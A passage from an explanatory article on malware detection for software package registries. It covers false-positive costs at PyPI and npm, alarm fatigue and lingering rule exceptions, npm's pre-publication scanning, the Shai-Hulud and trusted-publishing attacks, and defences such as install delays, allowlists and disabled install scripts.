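|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms a day | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms a day | 500 | 50 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% |
| Review time a day | 45 hours | 8 hours |

At the higher false-positive rate, the registry needs nearly six people working eight hours every day. One person can review only 96 of the 545 alarms. If chosen at random, those 96 would include about eight of the 45 malicious versions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alarms on which nobody makes a decision, which here would be 82%.

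Raising the threshold could help even though the detector would flag less malware. Suppose a higher threshold cuts recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The detector then raises 80 alarms a day, the reviewer checks them all, and the registry finds 30 malicious versions instead of eight.

A fixed threshold still leaves analysts idle on quiet days and with a backlog on busy ones. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) instead have analysts start with the riskiest alarm and work down the list until their time runs out, so the time available sets the effective threshold. The cost rule still shows whether the unreviewed alarms are risky enough to justify hiring another analyst.

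Their ranking uses simple rules rather than a trained model. An alarm moves up the list if, for example, its type is rare or the same machine has recently set off several different kinds of alarm. Across eight sets of alarms, the ranking's average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity that each detection rule's author assigned. Most of the data came from test networks, and the researchers assumed that every alarm takes equally long to check.

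Letting a model dismiss alarms is riskier than letting it rank them. In Canale's simulation, model triage dismissed 90% of false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks the detectors had caught.

### Twenty minutes a week at PyPI

Volunteers who run a registry may have much less time than the single reviewer in the example. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) draws on interviews with two people from the group that maintains PyPI and one academic researcher. According to the interviews, an administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 releases and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. At a minute each, those removals alone would take the full 20 minutes.

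The administrators considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high, although it would mean only two false alarms a week. If the detector also caught all 20 malicious packages, its precision would be 91%, so their objection was mainly about time. Vu and colleagues put the acceptable rate at 0.001% or less for checks that run after release. They say that checks that block a release need a still lower rate and an appeal process.

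The administrators worried much less about missed malware, because they thought most malicious packages reached almost no real users and a skilled attacker could always get past a scanner. They mainly wanted to clear out frequent, low-effort attacks. In terms of the cost rule, they thought a typical miss did little harm and their own time was valuable.

PyPI tried automated checks in 2020 and had stopped using them by 2022. In Vu and colleagues' tests, those checks flagged 59% of malicious packages and 15% of randomly chosen benign ones when they examined only the installation file. At 20,000 releases a week, a 15% false alarm rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms, which would take 50 hours to review at a minute each. Outside researchers did the scanning instead. They sorted through the false alarms themselves, partly for the publicity of finding malware, and reported the malware to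 PyPI.

Detectors have improved a great deal since then. *MalGuard* raised 144 alarms in 39 days on PyPI, or about 26 a week. Reviewing them at one minute each would take only slightly longer than the administrators' 20 minutes, but at five minutes each it would take more than two hours. The researchers had two people review every alarm. The interviews covered only two maintainers, and PyPI's staffing and priorities may have changed since 2022.

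### Alarm fatigue and permanent exceptions

Large organisations pay security analysts to review alarms, but false alarms can overwhelm even them. Uetz and colleagues describe alarm fatigue as the tendency of overwhelmed analysts to miss real attacks. Axelsson predicted this in 2000 from studies of other industries.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from real attacks, or about two to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly identified the behaviour they were designed to find, but that behaviour had a legitimate business reason. Better detection of the behaviour would not have removed those alerts, because analysts needed to know the reason for it.

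Analysts often respond to a noisy rule by adding an exception to it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of hand-written detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. These counts are approximate because about 17% of the changes that the researchers' software identified as new exceptions were something else.

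Old exceptions can help attackers. Of those that depended on a program's name or location, 64% would apply to any program with a matching filename, and an attacker can choose a filename without special privileges. The study covered hand-written rules, but a company that tells a learned detector to ignore any program with the Bitwarden importer's filename would create the same weakness.

Organisations can also switch an alarm off. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) says that the company paused its malware alerts in 2022. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for monitoring the packages a project uses, had been flagging companies' private packages that shared a name with malicious public ones. The alerts returned in March 2026, but only for users who turn them on.

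There is less evidence on how analysts behave. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which examines how to present a model's confidence to analysts, describes a 40-person experiment but leaves it for future work. The studies by Uetz and colleagues and by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured alerts and rules, so neither shows how many real attacks a tired analyst misses.

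### npm scans packages before release

npm, which GitHub owns, has changed its approach during 2026. In April, GitHub said that it already scanned every version for malware, and that a person confirmed each detection before the company acted. npm received more than 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious, and GitHub warned that a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. Even with no false alarms, reviewing 200 malicious packages at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours a day.

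GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (28 July 2026) announced that npm would scan new packages before anyone could install them. Depending on the result, npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The scan typically takes about five minutes but sometimes takes 15 or more. Publishers of blocked packages may receive a notice with the option to appeal.

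The announcement also created a label for "dual-use" packages, legitimate software with functions that a scanner may mistake for malware. A password-recovery library might need this label. Maintainers of these packages must declare the functions, explain their intended use in a separate file and publish with two-factor authentication. Later versions must keep the declaration, but it does not guarantee approval.

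OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but argued that GitHub could not have people review hundreds of detections a day and still promise a decision in five minutes. GitHub could do both if five minutes is the usual wait for packages that pass, and suspicious ones wait longer for a reviewer. GitHub does not say whether a person confirms outright blocks. It has also not published how long appeals take, or the scanner's recall and false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many of its alarms are correct.

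OpenSourceMalware expected the scan to miss attacks that unfold over time but to catch anything that reused known code from Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish more infected packages. Six weeks later, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, the security company Aikido claimed that the scan had missed four new npm packages containing a file identical to one from a Shai-Hulud attack in May. Security companies had published the file's digest, so a simple blocklist could have caught it. npm had not replied to ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared.

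Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later* describes the packages as having passed the scan. Aikido sells competing security products, and its account is unconfirmed. GitHub's announcement gave no start date for the new process, so the process might not yet have covered these packages. Four packages are also far too few to estimate the scanner's overall recall. If npm did scan them, however, it failed at one of the easiest parts of malware detection, and a better classifier would not be the obvious remedy.

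### What a clean result leaves open

A package that passes a scan is less likely to be malicious, but the scan does not prove it is safe. In the illustrative registry, five of the 50 malicious versions pass each day, so about one in 10,000 versions that pass is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. A company that installed 1,000 of the versions that passed, chosen at random, would have roughly a 10% chance of installing at least one malicious version.

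Some tools only check whether anyone has already reported a package. Dependabot's malware alerts, for example, depend on GitHub's database of security advisories, so a malicious package may raise no alert because nobody has written an advisory for it yet. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that eight malicious packages had passed 40,000 downloads and that advisories did not cover some of the threats.

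An attacker can also gain control of a trusted publisher's account. npm's "trusted publishing" lets a project's automated build system release a package without a stored password, and a signed provenance record shows where the package came from. This makes stolen passwords less useful, but it does not help if an attacker can change the project's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes an attack in September 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's account to alter a project and its release process. The build system then published a malicious version with a valid provenance record that correctly identified the project. The malicious version remained the latest for about 36 minutes.

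In August, all ten malicious versions described in Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also had valid provenance. Researchers found that npm had identified trusted projects by name, without checking their permanent ID numbers. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a project, an outsider could sometimes register the old name and publish in its place. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that GitHub has released fixes and that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

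A correct verdict can also become out of date. JFrog's *npm v12's Biggest Security Change* describes an attack in which packages from a project called Mastra gained a new dependency, easy-day-js, with a setting that accepted compatible later versions. The attacker published a malicious version of easy-day-js the next day, and new installations of the Mastra packages downloaded it automatically. A scanner could have examined the Mastra packages and found nothing harmful in their code, but it would have had another chance to detect the attack when the malicious version reached npm. If a program instead downloads its harmful code from the attacker's own server, the registry never receives that code.

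### Waiting three days

Some defences do not require judging whether a particular package is malicious. The simplest is to wait before installing a new version, so that others have time to find problems. Since July 2026, GitHub has made Dependabot wait three days before it proposes a routine update, while security updates still go out immediately.

Recent attacks suggest that even a short wait can help. The malicious Bitwarden package was available for 93 minutes and the one in the GHAPPIER attack for about 36. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release in October that researchers detected about 11 minutes after publication. However, attacks found quickly are more likely to appear in such a list. The package that Koi found was still on npm almost two years after a scanner first flagged it, so a three-day wait would not have helped.

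Waiting also depends on somebody examining the package in the meantime. If every user waited and nobody scanned new releases, the attack would just start three days later. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that one critic called waiting a low-tech answer from a company that owns both npm and advanced tools for analysing code. A supporter replied that delays give scanners more time and still work when attackers disguise their code. Waiting and scanning complement each other, since a slow sandbox test that npm could not finish in five minutes might easily finish in three days.

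Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes itself. A developer, or an AI agent working for one, can still install a version published a minute ago. Help Net Security cites an estimate by Bloom Security that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. A control at installation can cover these cases. Zorz (2026), in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, describes one that lets companies block known malware and very recent versions.

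### Allowlists and install scripts

An allowlist permits only packages that someone has approved. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends requiring one-time approval for each new dependency and a wait of 24 to 72 hours for new versions. Approval makes it harder for an attacker to trick a developer into installing an unfamiliar package with a misleading name.

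A list of approved names does not help when attackers take over a package already on it, as they did with Axios. Approving exact versions would solve this, but every update would then need another decision. If reviewing a version took five minutes, 350 new versions a month would take about 29 hours. Reviewers with that workload might start approving everything, which would bring back alarm fatigue.

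Companies can also limit what a package may do during installation. npm has traditionally let packages run their own scripts then, before the developer has used any of their code. GitHub says that version 12 of npm turns these scripts off by default, although users can allow individual ones. This default would have stopped the installation scripts in the Axios attack and the October release, but not the GHAPPIER malware, which ran only when someone started the program.

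Some legitimate packages need install scripts, so the change will break projects that rely on them until their developers approve the exceptions. A developer who approves every script to get a project working again gains no protection. Limiting what the installed program can do later, such as which files it can read, would cover more attacks but require more decisions about what each program needs.

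Publishers can also use staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker who controlled only the build system could then prepare a malicious version but not release it. Staged publishing is optional, so a package's users depend on its maintainers to turn it on.
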